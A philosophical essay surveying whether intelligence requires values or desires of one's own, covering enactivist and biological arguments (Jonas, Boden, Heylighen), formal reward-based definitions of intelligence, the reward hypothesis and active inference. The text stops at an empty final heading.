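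These cases are imaginary, and being able to describe a Vulcan doesn't mean one is possible. In humans, feelings may be what makes a ranking of options affect attention and action. Someone who lost them might still be able to say which option is better but not act on that judgment.

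## Arguments that values must come from a living body

### Staying alive as a standard

Many of the feelings that move people to act, such as hunger, thirst and pain, concern a body that can starve or come to harm. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that all caring begins with such a body. He was arguing against the founders of cybernetics, who explained purpose in terms of feedback loops. A torpedo that steers towards its target can sense and move, but Jonas denied that this is enough for purpose, because something between the sensing and the moving has to be concerned about the result. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) quotes his explanation of what the torpedo lacks. A feedback mechanism exists whether or not it is running, but an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence", and because it may fail, it is concerned with going on.

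The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-maintenance autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making, and took it to be the defining property of living things. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger describes the process in a single cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids, which fold and join into working parts only in the right chemical surroundings. The cell's membrane maintains those surroundings by controlling what enters and leaves, and the metabolism makes the membrane's components. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but is built by other firms.

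The standard example in this literature is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its parts are always breaking down, so it will die unless it keeps replacing them. Sugar provides the energy and materials for this, while some other chemicals damage the membrane or block the metabolism. So sugar is good for the bacterium and those chemicals are bad for it, by the standard of whether it stays alive. No designer chose that standard, and it would hold even if nobody had ever seen a bacterium.

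The bacterium also acts by this standard. It can't see where the sugar is, so it compares the current concentration with that of a moment ago. While the concentration is rising, the bacterium mostly swims straight, and when it falls, the bacterium tumbles and heads in a new direction. Repeated corrections take it to the food. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) sets three conditions for being an agent, and the bacterium meets them all. It marks itself off from its surroundings, its own constitution makes some things good for it and others bad, and it regulates its dealings with its surroundings accordingly.

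Autopoiesis alone doesn't explain the swimming. A cell either keeps producing itself or it doesn't, and a starving cell is as much alive as a well-fed one, so autopoiesis doesn't make one condition better than the other. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a second requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system registers that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and acts before it reaches them. Froese and Ziemke accept both requirements. They are enactivists, who hold that an organism's surroundings mean something to it because it has to keep itself going under precarious conditions, in which it may fail.

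Froese and Ziemke argue that robots fall short of this even when engineers build in what is called motivation. One of their examples is a robot with two extra inputs, for hunger and thirst, that change how it behaves. They argue that the robot has no desire to drink, because only an observer gives the inputs that meaning. An observer does supply the labels, but the receptors with which a bacterium detects sugar are also only inputs, and nothing in them marks sugar as good. The difference must lie in what happens to the whole system when it ignores the input. A bacterium that ignores sugar dies, whereas a robot that ignores its "hunger" input may stop moving but stays intact.

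Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that the step from a precarious metabolism to a meaningful perspective isn't logically necessary. They recommend it because it makes a coherent theory possible. They also say that the shortcomings of robots might not matter to engineers. They want to explain natural minds, and they don't argue that a machine without a metabolism must be unintelligent.

### From "can cease to exist" to "good for"

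Many things can cease to exist without anything being good or bad for them. When the tide destroys a sandcastle, this isn't bad for the sandcastle. Jonas could reply that a sandcastle does nothing to keep itself in existence. But a candle flame does, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that fuels it. People say that a draught is bad for a candle, but hardly anyone thinks the flame cares whether it goes out.

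*Life as Plasmas* (2026) adopts the philosopher Mark Bickhard's distinction between a flame and a bacterium. A flame sustains itself, but it can't change what it does to find better conditions. A bacterium can, because it senses a chemical gradient and switches between swimming and tumbling. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, and the paper places the beginning of meaning there. That is a sensible place to draw a line. But since both the flame and the bacterium can go out of existence, the difference between them is that the bacterium can detect a change for the worse and respond to it. A robot vacuum cleaner that heads for its charger when its battery runs low can do that too.

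An enactivist will answer that the vacuum cleaner survives a flat battery, while a bacterium doesn't survive starvation. The contrast is less sharp than Jonas made it. Fertility clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen for years and thaw them alive, so an organism can survive with its metabolism at a standstill. Engineers could also build a robot that kept its program and everything it had learned in memory that goes blank when the power fails. That robot would have to keep finding electricity or lose everything that made it the robot it was. It would be odd if replacing its hard disk with this kind of memory gave it something to care about.

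*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) objects that sugar has no meaning for the bacterium and that the meaning is only in the observer's head, which is what critics of AI say about robots. *The Problem of Meaning* holds that the bacterium's norms don't depend on an observer. Both are partly right. Sugar keeps the bacterium alive whether or not anyone is watching, but counting survival as success for the bacterium is a further assumption that the chemistry doesn't establish.

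This assumption matters most for animals whose behavior kills them. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies. If the salmon's own standard is self-maintenance, it gets nearly everything wrong. If its own standard is whatever guides its attention and action, spawning is good by that standard, but that standard doesn't come from self-maintenance. Heylighen avoids this problem by making fitness, which covers survival, growth and reproduction, the basic value. But then the standard comes from natural selection rather than from the danger of dying.

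*A Matter of Time* (2026) claims, more cautiously, that a precarious self-maintaining system can succeed or fail because some courses of events preserve it and others lead to its breakdown. The paper doesn't count this as agency in the full sense, because such a system may do no more than restore its balance after a disturbance. On this reading, precariousness explains very well why evaluation arose in living things, since lineages that did nothing to prevent their own breakdown died out. But it doesn't rule out evaluation arising in something else for a different reason.

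### Boden on needs

Margaret Boden, who wrote about the philosophy of AI for more than forty years, reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. *Robot says* (Boden, 2018), an essay in *Aeon*, begins with John Marcher, a Henry James character who believes that something sets him apart from everyone else. At the end of the story, he learns that no one has ever really mattered to him. Boden remarks that this makes him different from other people but similar to AI systems, to which nothing matters.

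Her argument relies on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which rises from food and warmth through safety, belonging and esteem to personal growth. She thinks that what people care about rests on these needs, even when the connection is remote. A man may queue for rye bread because he is hungry, to impress a guest with cucumber sandwiches, to test the loaf for a poisonous fungus, or to set a record by eating fifty loaves. A computer's goals, by contrast, always trace back to some person's. The Go program AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, whereas Garry Kasparov was devastated when a chess computer beat him in 1997.

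Boden didn't expect later machines to be different. She wrote that only "autonomously existing systems" have needs, and she took these to be living organisms. In *AI : lack of goals is a symptom of the problem*, a blog post that quotes her essay at length, Taylor (2018) asks why a physical system made of silicon couldn't have needs if people are physical systems that have them. Boden accused the AI researcher Steve Omohundro of begging the question by assuming that AI systems could care about their goals, but Taylor points out that she assumes they can't.

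Taylor is right about this. The essay moves from "autonomously existing" to "living" without an argument that only living things could exist autonomously. Jonas offers such an argument, but the cases of the frozen embryo and the robot with no hard disk count against it.

Needs and desires are also different. A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C but may never have heard of it, and a smoker craves cigarettes he would be better off without. So even if computers had no needs, it wouldn't follow without further argument that they had no desires. Boden could reply that the smoker's craving still comes from needs, because nicotine acts on a system that evolved to serve them. Her argument would then be about where desires come from.

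Boden also said that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling", according to her *New York Times* obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025). That may well be true, but Chalmers's Vulcans have goals without feeling too. In *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, a British Academy interview, she doubted that robots would take over, both because she didn't think they would be intelligent enough and because she didn't think they would want to. These reasons are separate, so a machine could in principle become intelligent enough and remain as indifferent as Marcher. Her argument about needs therefore supports the biological claim but does not bear on the acquisition and use claims.

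### Inherent values and acquired preferences

Heylighen defends the biological claim in more detail than Boden and has a much higher opinion of language models. On his account, values began with the membranes of the first cells, which let food in and kept poisons out. Later organisms evolved internal checks that stand in for natural selection, so that an animal can abandon a bad course of action before it proves fatal. Pain, for example, makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can foresee the pain avoids the bush altogether. Hormones, immune reactions and the sense of balance also serve as such checks, and Heylighen stresses that no part of the body combines their results into a single score.

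An AI system has nothing like this, he argues, because its function is to produce something other than itself, such as an answer. A data centre takes in electricity and gives off heat, but its staff and equipment manage both. If the power failed, the model would stop without doing anything to restore power. He therefore credits language models with acquired preferences, picked up from human texts and from people's ratings of their answers, but not with inherent values. He also denies that they have drives or feelings, and doesn't think a robot body would supply them, because a robot is mostly hard, inert material that needs only a charged battery, whereas a living body is sensitive to every change in the conditions that keep it alive.

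He does grant them intelligence, guided by the values they absorb from human writing. So on his view a system can be intelligent without a self-maintaining body, which it needs only to have drives and feelings of its own.

The data-centre example depends on what engineers have connected the model to. Suppose they let a model monitor its own servers, gave it a budget for spare parts and told it to keep itself running. It would then act when the power failed. Heylighen would presumably call this another acquired preference, since it came from an instruction. That is a fair description, but it shows that his distinction concerns where a value came from more than what the value does. He also does not restrict feeling to biology in principle. He thinks that to feel, an artificial system would have to produce and maintain itself as an organism does, and that nobody is ready to build one. However,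 artificial-life projects such as *OpenLife* (2026) already work with agents whose activity helps keep them in existence.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also connects feeling with life. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Philosophers call this kind of view biological naturalism. If it is correct, no computer program feels pleasure or pain merely by running. That would limit a program's intelligence only if intelligence required feeling as well as evaluation.

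Jaeger starts from the same biology as Heylighen but reaches a much harsher conclusion. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* argues that the first goal of any organism is to go on existing, while an algorithm's goals "are ultimately always imposed from outside". On this view, even the cleverest language model can't set its own goals, and algorithms will always be tools for real agents. In 2024 Jaeger, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and others extended this to the problem of relevance. They argued that an organism has to turn a messy situation into a definite problem before it can apply any rules to it. Organisms can do this because of the way living things are organised, they said, and no algorithm can fully capture the process.

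If Jaeger and his colleagues are right, no program could be generally intelligent, because it could never work out for itself what a situation was about. Language models are strong evidence against this conclusion. People bring them vague complaints about a rash, a landlord or a crashing program, and the models turn these into definite problems and often solve them. They can do this even if their sense of relevance comes from human authors, as Heylighen thinks and a defender of the 2024 argument could reply.

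*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that no program could have standards of its own, because a device computes something only under an interpretation that an observer assigns to it. The same pattern of voltages might stand for a number or a letter, so whether the device has made a mistake depends on the interpretation. An organism's failures don't depend on one, since a dead bacterium is dead however anyone describes it. This may be a good argument about programs in the abstract, but a running computer is also a physical object. If a robot's controller drives it off a cliff, the robot is broken however anyone interprets its voltages. Facts about computation therefore don't settle whether such a machine could have standards of its own.

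*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also holds that norms arise from an organism's need to maintain itself, but it finds part of what is needed in reinforcement learning, because the learner continually assesses how well it is doing. The remaining disagreement is about who or what supplied the learner's standard.

### Whether the origin of a standard matters

A reader commented on Taylor's post that no human chose to feel hunger, any more than a Sidewinder missile chose to seek heat. Genes gave people hunger, and engineers gave the missile its target. If a goal belongs to someone else just because it came from outside, people don't have goals of their own either.

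A defender of the biological claim can point out that natural selection has no purposes, so hunger serves only the hungry person's purpose, whereas the missile's goal serves an air force. But a desire can belong to an animal even if it was bred into the animal for someone else's purposes. Shepherds bred border collies to herd sheep, and a collie wants to herd even when there are no sheep, when it may try to round up children instead. The desire is the collie's own because it governs what the dog notices, learns and does. Heylighen explains the submissiveness of AI systems in a similar way, by saying that people select them for usefulness. The collie example doesn't prove that a machine could have desires, since collies were bred from living animals that already had needs, but it does show that a machine wouldn't lack desires merely because somebody chose its goals.

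A second imaginary case separates self-production from natural selection, two ideas that Heylighen conflates. Suppose chemists assembled a bacterium from bottled ingredients, identical to a natural one molecule for molecule. It would feed, divide and swim towards sugar. By Jonas's reasoning, sugar would be good for it from the start, because it would have to keep itself going like any other bacterium. If values came only from natural selection, sugar would have no value for it, although it might come to have value for its descendants after selection had acted on them. It seems absurd that sugar could be good for the natural bacterium but not for its identical copy.

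History may also determine what a mental state is about. Hearts both pump blood and make noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. Some philosophers explain mental content in a similar way, in a theory called teleosemantics. A frog snaps at flies and at small black pellets. On one version of the theory, the brain signal that triggers the snap is about food, because it evolved by helping frogs catch food. A newly made frog with no ancestors would snap at the same things, but its signal might not be about anything.

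Even if teleosemantics is true, it doesn't clearly favour organisms, because training gives a machine a history of selection too. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a faster form of the trial and error that underlies evolution, in which successful responses survive and unsuccessful ones disappear. If selection by results can make a frog's signal be about food, it is hard to see why it couldn't make a program's signal be about winning at Go.

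Where an evaluating mechanism came from does not affect what a system can do with it. A bacterium made by chemists would find sugar as well as any other, and a frog without ancestors would catch as many flies as an ordinary frog. General intelligence is an ability, so the mechanism's origin matters to it only if nothing but evolution or a living body could produce such a mechanism. The biological arguments describe one way of producing it and barely address the alternatives.

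### Caring without biology

Ma and Narayanan distinguish embodiment, which they define as presence in physical space, from grounding, the connection between symbols and outside things. They argue that grounding doesn't require a body, because a program can get it from a digital environment that responds to what it does. They point to programs without bodies that learned chess and Go, or discovered mathematical algorithms, through trial and error in settings with consistent rules. They admit that every generally intelligent creature so far has been an organism, but argue that this doesn't mean every possible one must be.

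Ma and Narayanan also explain why bodies seemed so important. Survival, they say, is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a changing world, and organisms needed intelligence to achieve it. In their view, a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently rich digital world could require just as much intelligence. This overstates how much intelligence survival takes. Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years, and a few bristlecone pines now alive are over four thousand years old. Human intelligence came from something more specific than the need to stay alive, such as the way our ancestors found food or dealt with each other. But this correction helps Ma and Narayanan's case, because a digital world might reproduce those demands without the danger of death.

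An enactivist would object that survival isn't one goal among others. A program can give up trying to make money and carry on running, while an animal that gives up eating soon has no goals at all. Ma and Narayanan could accept every word of this, since they think that an algorithm could be intelligent without caring about anything. They are arguing about what intelligence requires, and most enactivists are arguing about what it takes for something to matter. (Ma and Narayanan do concede that artificial intelligence will probably come first to embodied systems, because rich and consistent digital worlds are hard to build. Language models have made that look doubtful.)

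Daniel Dennett argued for most of his career that being a mind depends on how something is organised, not what it is made of. He kept that view but changed his mind about what organisation a mind needs. According to *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, he suggested in 2017 that a genuine mind must be made of parts that have simpler forms of caring and agency themselves. Neurons, unlike transistors, are cells that have to keep themselves alive. Dennett drew on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who traces purpose back to pairs of physical processes that would each run down alone but slow each other's decline. More elaborate purposes can build on these pairs.

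The talk develops this into a theory that complex desires are made up of simpler ones, and illustrates it by comparing a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation that replaces an employee goes on pursuing profit, but a club's goals shift when it gains or loses members, because they are a compromise among what its members want. The club's goals are also harder to satisfy falsely. Someone could satisfy a bare profit motive by altering numbers in a spreadsheet, but to fool the club they would have to deceive each member about something different. AlphaGo resembles the corporation because it has a detailed model of the game but only one simple goal, and language models may resemble it too. The philosopher Keith Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means related to wanting.

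This theory requires a certain arrangement of parts but not cells, and according to the abstract, a non-biological system could have that arrangement. The theory therefore includes the enactivists' idea that caring has to be built from the bottom up, but contradicts the claim that it has to be biological.

It is less clear whether the theory makes the right demand. Substitutes such as saccharin and pornography can satisfy human desires even though billions of living cells are involved, so having many caring parts offers limited protection against being fooled. Corporations are a difficult case for the view that thin goals make for a weak mind, since they design airliners and volunteer clubs seldom do, though this may be because their employees have rich desires of their own. But Frankish's phrase already allows a system to be rich in knowledge and poor in wants, so the theory is better read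 as an account of caring than as a limit on intelligence.

Thomas Doctor, the biologist Michael Levin and colleagues take the opposite view in a 2022 paper, drawing on biology and Buddhist thought to argue that care drives intelligence. They define stress as the gap between how things are and how they should be for a system, care as the concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the ability to find ways of doing so. By these definitions, cells can have all three, and so in principle can machines. Systems differ in how far their care extends. A bacterium's care extends to nearby sugar over the next few moments, while a person may work for strangers or for grandchildren not yet born. The paper argues that a system that comes to care about more things meets problems it otherwise wouldn't, and becomes more intelligent by working on them.

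Part of this is true by definition. If intelligence means skill at relieving stress, then it can't exist without something that counts as stress, and a thermostat in a cold room has a little of both. But the idea that wider care leads to greater intelligence is a causal claim, and a version of the acquisition claim. It fits some familiar facts about people. For example, parents of a child with a rare disease sometimes learn a surprising amount of genetics.

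Pretraining fits this account less well. A language model learns some genetics, tax law and Peruvian history, all by predicting text. The breadth of its knowledge reflects how many things the people who wrote the text cared about. Unless training has also made the model care about those things, its knowledge covers far more than it cares about.

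## What formal theories of goals and prediction show

### A measure of intelligence with a goal built in

Doctor, Levin and colleagues made concern part of intelligence by definition. Legg and Hutter (2007) did something similar in *Universal Intelligence*, which defines intelligence mathematically. Their definition refers to goals, so they needed a way to tell any agent what its goal was. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and some agents, such as dogs, wouldn't understand an explanation in words. Legg and Hutter therefore used rewards, as animal trainers do. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but the environment determines what earns it.

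An agent's intelligence is then its expected reward, added up over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. The sum covers every environment that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

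The weighting favours agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation would score higher. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter designed, gets the highest score. But no computer can calculate K exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The scores also depend on which machine the programs are written for, a choice that *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*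 (2023) calls "highly nontrivial".

An agent that ignores reward can't do well on this measure. Suppose an agent has two buttons and sees only its reward. In one environment, the left button gives a reward of 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second and so on, while the right button gives none. A second environment swaps the buttons. An agent that ignores reward behaves the same way in both, so its total rewards in the two environments add up to 1, whichever buttons it presses. An agent that presses left first, and switches if it gets no reward, gets a total of 1 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second.

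This makes the definition claim true by stipulation. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective, but they set this possibility aside as unobservable. On their measure, understanding raises an agent's score only if it leads to reward. They describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that discovered every law of this environment would score no better there than one that did nothing.

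The measure of intelligence described in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) doesn't require evaluative desire. It places no restrictions on an agent's internal workings. The agent only has to produce output and receive input that includes a reward signal, and it could treat that signal as a report of what the examiner wants without caring about the result.

Chollet's definition leads to a different answer. He calls a system efficient if it needs little built-in knowledge and practice to learn a new skill. In one of his original ARC puzzles, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. It receives no reward while it works. Somebody has to mark the answer, so the test involves evaluation, but the definition doesn't require the system to rank any outcome above another. Legg and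 Hutter chose to measure success, while Chollet chose to measure how efficiently a system learns, and the mathematics makes each choice precise without showing which is right.

### Which goals fit into one number

Legg and Hutter's measure covers every kind of goal only if a single stream of numbers can express every kind of goal. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that it can. As he states it, everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. It is trivially true if a goal is just a prescribed way of behaving, because, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, a designer can give a reward of +1 for each prescribed action and −1 for any other.

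A more interesting reading treats a goal as a set of preferences. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) considered preferences between histories and between gambles on histories. A history is the whole sequence of what an agent observes and does. They proved that a "Markov" reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, can express such preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from the standard theory of rational choice, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

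| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Refusing to rank justice against mercy, or to call them equal |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which is better | Maximising earnings within a limit on average risk |
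| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of death, however small, for any gain |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two histories can shrink the gap between them but not reverse it | Wanting two successive choices to differ |

The independence condition rules out some sensible goals. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot wants it to earn as much as possible, provided that its average safety score doesn't fall below 0. Driving carefully earns 1 with a safety score of 0, driving fast earns 3 with a score of −1, and staying parked earns 0 with a score of +1. The owner prefers careful driving to fast driving because fast driving breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the robot parked half the time. Mixing fast driving with parking earns 1.5 with an average safety score of 0, which is allowed, while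 mixing careful driving with parking earns only 0.5. The owner now prefers the mix with fast driving. This reversal violates independence, so no reward of this kind can express the owner's goal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case.

The last condition explains a result that *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already proved. In the paper, Alice has a task in mind and tries to get Bob to do it by choosing his rewards. Suppose Bob keeps walking back and forth between two rooms and wears a red or a blue hat in each. Alice only wants the colours in the two rooms to differ. To make both acceptable patterns best, she has to make red and blue equally good in each room, but then Bob loses nothing by wearing red in both. Alice can solve the problem by letting the reward depend on which hat Bob wore last, which amounts to giving him a memory.

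Such cases also arise among randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues tested tasks in small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the tasks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) looks for the same kind of limit in tasks that involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or what an agent could do as well as what it does.

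*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis rules out goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. This seems a real drawback, since someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may think neither is better and still not think they are equally good.

The robot's owner and Alice both rank outcomes as better or worse, so the goals that can't be expressed as a single number still involve evaluation. Even if the reward hypothesis is false, that is not evidence that an intelligent system could do without evaluation.

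The hypothesis also wouldn't show that intelligence needs an internal evaluator, even if it were true. In a footnote, Bowling and colleagues suggest that any system able to achieve every goal would have to maximise expected reward, "at least implicitly". But the imaginary chess program that plays from a gigantic table also implicitly maximises its expected wins, although nothing inside it ranks positions. The theorem also applies whether the preferences belong to the agent or to its designer, so it can't show whose standard the agent follows.

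### Reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes a bolder hypothesis, that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Its example is a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Maximising one simple reward in a complicated world therefore requires perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence.

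The choice of reward may not matter much. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and found a company. Their empirical evidence is narrower and comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from only wins and losses. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody rewarded it for either. The same method worked in chess. Course slides from McGill University describe their paper as a "thought experiment", which seems fair.

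The hypothesis is that maximising reward is enough to produce general intelligence. Something else might produce it too.

Near the end of the paper, however, Silver and colleagues come close to claiming necessity. Like Ma and Narayanan, they argue that prediction alone can't select actions. They add that learning from human data can't be enough for an intelligence that pursues non-human goals in non-human environments. A large dataset about squirrels collecting nuts, for instance, probably wouldn't show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. They suggest that in environments as complex as the natural world, reinforcement learning agents "may be the only feasible solutions".

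The argument about prediction relies on McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which already includes goals. The argument about human data is stronger. To find out how to do something no human has done, a system probably needs some way of telling whether its attempts are working. This gives the acquisition claim some support, but it is a conjecture about how far learners can generalise from data, which Silver and colleagues do not prove. A learner might also treat "that worked" as information about the problem, as the test-taker in the sorting task could.

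Most of the criticism is about whether a single numerical reward is enough. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) propose replacing it with a list of numbers, one for each objective. A weighted sum can make a good compromise impossible to choose. Suppose one route scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the third route always scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5, so the third never wins. The designer could avoid this by rewarding each journey with the lower of its two scores. But no formula that gives a single number can represent some preferences, such as caring about speed only when two routes are exactly equally safe.

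Vamplew and colleagues' best argument is that general intelligence must be able to adapt quickly to new priorities, because goals change over a lifetime. An animal that has learned separately where food and water are can switch to water as soon as it gets thirsty. If it had learned only one total value for each place, it would have to start again. They also point out that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours, and that animals have distinct biological systems for the two. But they still think intelligence comes from maximising rewards, and they agree that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation. If they are right, a general intelligence needs more evaluation than Silver and colleagues supposed.

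A forum post called *Reward Is Not Enough* makes a related point about a bird learning to sing. Suppose the bird's brain gives more reward the better its song sounds, and the same reward affects how the bird divides its time between practising and looking for food. A young bird that sings badly needs the most practice but gets the least reward for it. One solution is to use one reward to train the singing and another to divide up the bird's time, which would again mean more evaluation.

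Other critics reject the explanation altogether. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that maximising reward doesn't explain knowledge, language, perception and much else. He traces the idea to behaviourism and to economists' view that people maximise gain. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says that Silver and colleagues keep asserting it instead of offering specific evidence. The squirrel example is open to Haas's objection that a theorist can find a reward behind anything, but AlphaZero's programmers fixed the reward before anyone knew which abilities would result.

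Silver and colleagues also take the reward as given. Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, ask what the reward should be for an agent whose goal is to survive. The obvious choice has two values, one for being alive and one for being dead, but a single agent can't learn from it because the value doesn't change until the agent dies. Evolution can use it because it works on many agents, most of which die. Pain and pleasure can stand in for this reward, as Heylighen said of pain, but they are unreliable, and an animal sometimes has to endure pain to survive. Potapov and colleagues conclude that it is "very difficult to specify a good value function prior to intelligence", and that an agent with general intelligence should either start with strong biases or learn better values during its life.

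If so, values and understanding have to develop together. But an agent that revises its values needs some standard for judging the new ones better, so it can't start with no values. Infants may be a good example, since they start with little more than comfort and distress and come to care about fairness and sports.

### Predictions in place of desires

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, seems to do without reward and desire. On this theory, an agent has a model of how hidden features of the world cause what it senses. It both revises the model and acts on the world to keep surprise low. The surprise of an outcome is −log P, where P is its probability, so less probable outcomes are more surprising.

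*Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that scores each course of action by how much it expects to learn and by how probable the resulting outcomes are according to its "prior preferences". These are prior beliefs about which outcomes it will meet, and they give high probabilities to outcomes such as being fed. Both parts of the score keep the agent from sitting in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens, as a creature that avoided surprise might otherwise be expected to do.

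For example, suppose an agent's prior preferences give a probability of 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold. Action A will make it warm with probability 0.8, and action B with probability 0.5. The agent expects to learn equally much from either, so only the preferences matter. It takes the logarithm of each preferred probability and averages them according to how likely each outcome is:

A: 0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.54

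B: 0.5 × ln 0.9 + 0.5 × ln 0.1 ≈ −1.20

A has the higher score, so the agent chooses A, even though nobody gave it a reward for warmth. A reinforcement learner that got a reward of 2.2 for being warm and 0 for being cold would make the same choice, because its expected reward would be 1.76 from A and 1.10 from B. The gap between A and B is 0.66 for both agents. The preferred probabilities have the same effect as a reward, since ln 0.9 and ln 0.1 differ by about 2.2.

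Sajid and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that the distinction is "in one sense" false, because a reward can be read as the logarithm of a preferred probability and the other way round. They add that matching a distribution is different from maximising a reward. If one heater works every time and another works nine times out of ten, an agent that maximised warmth would choose the first. An agent trying to match its preferred probabilities would choose the second, which delivers exactly 0.9. (Which of these an active inference agent does depends on the other terms in its score. With expected learning held equal, as above, it would choose the reliable heater.)

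Other researchers translate between the two frameworks. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) treat the quantity that active inference agents minimise as a value function with its sign reversed. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) mentions agents that take their preferences directly from the reward functions of existing test environments.

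Sajid and colleagues also removed the reward from a simulated task in which an agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. A standard reinforcement learner then had nothing to guide it. The active inference agent kept exploring to improve its model of the lake, but so did a more sophisticated reinforcement learner that tracked its own uncertainty. The exploring agents evaluated in a thin sense, because they ranked actions by how much they would learn from them. A network in pretraining doesn't rank actions this way, since it processes whatever text comes next.

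In another version, the active inference agent learned its preferences from the outcomes it experienced. It came to favour the kind of situation it was used to, even if a reinforcement learner would rank it as the worst available. This small example shows that a system can acquire a standard nobody chose for it, and that the standard needn't be sensible.

Philosophers disagree about whether active inference eliminates desire or renames it. The Humean view holds that desires move people to act and that beliefs alone never do. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe how Andy Clark tries to replace this division with one kind of state that serves as both belief and desire. Clark treats a desire as a prediction of what one would observe if one acted. A thirsty woman falsely predicts that she is drinking, then removes the error by getting a drink. The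 strength of her desire is the weight her brain gives the prediction.

Colin Klein objects that predictions alone don't explain why anyone acts on them. Junker and colleagues also report a second argument of his. For a thirsty person's prediction that she will drink to make her act, she must keep it despite contrary evidence. Otherwise, she could remove the error by accepting that she won't drink. But she has to give the prediction up when she learns that the water is contaminated. Clark could add conditions, such as "I drink when thirsty unless the water is contaminated", but the list of exceptions would never end. With a separate desire, she can stop wanting the water without changing her other beliefs. The psychologist Daniel Yon and colleagues likewise argue that a theory needs distinct beliefs and desires to explain some central features of thought and behaviour.

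Junker and colleagues think the answer depends on the version of the theory. In the older version, optimistic predictions drive action directly, without separate desires. In the newer version, which includes the warm and cold example, an agent can believe it is in one state and prefer another, so the theory includes desires under a different name. They conclude that the theory can have only one kind of mental state or explain all action, but not both.

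This seems right about the warm and cold agent. After a month in the cold, its forecast probability of warmth would fall, but its preferred probability could stay at 0.9 and keep sending it towards heaters. A number that ranks outcomes and guides action regardless of the forecast is an evaluation. Even if Clark is right about the thirsty woman, her prediction of drinking still makes drinking the target and other outcomes errors to remove. Active inference therefore gives no reason to reject the use claim for evaluation. Whether the preferences are also desires depends on whether they are the agent's own, and in the example a programmer chose them.

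### What an imitator can learn about values
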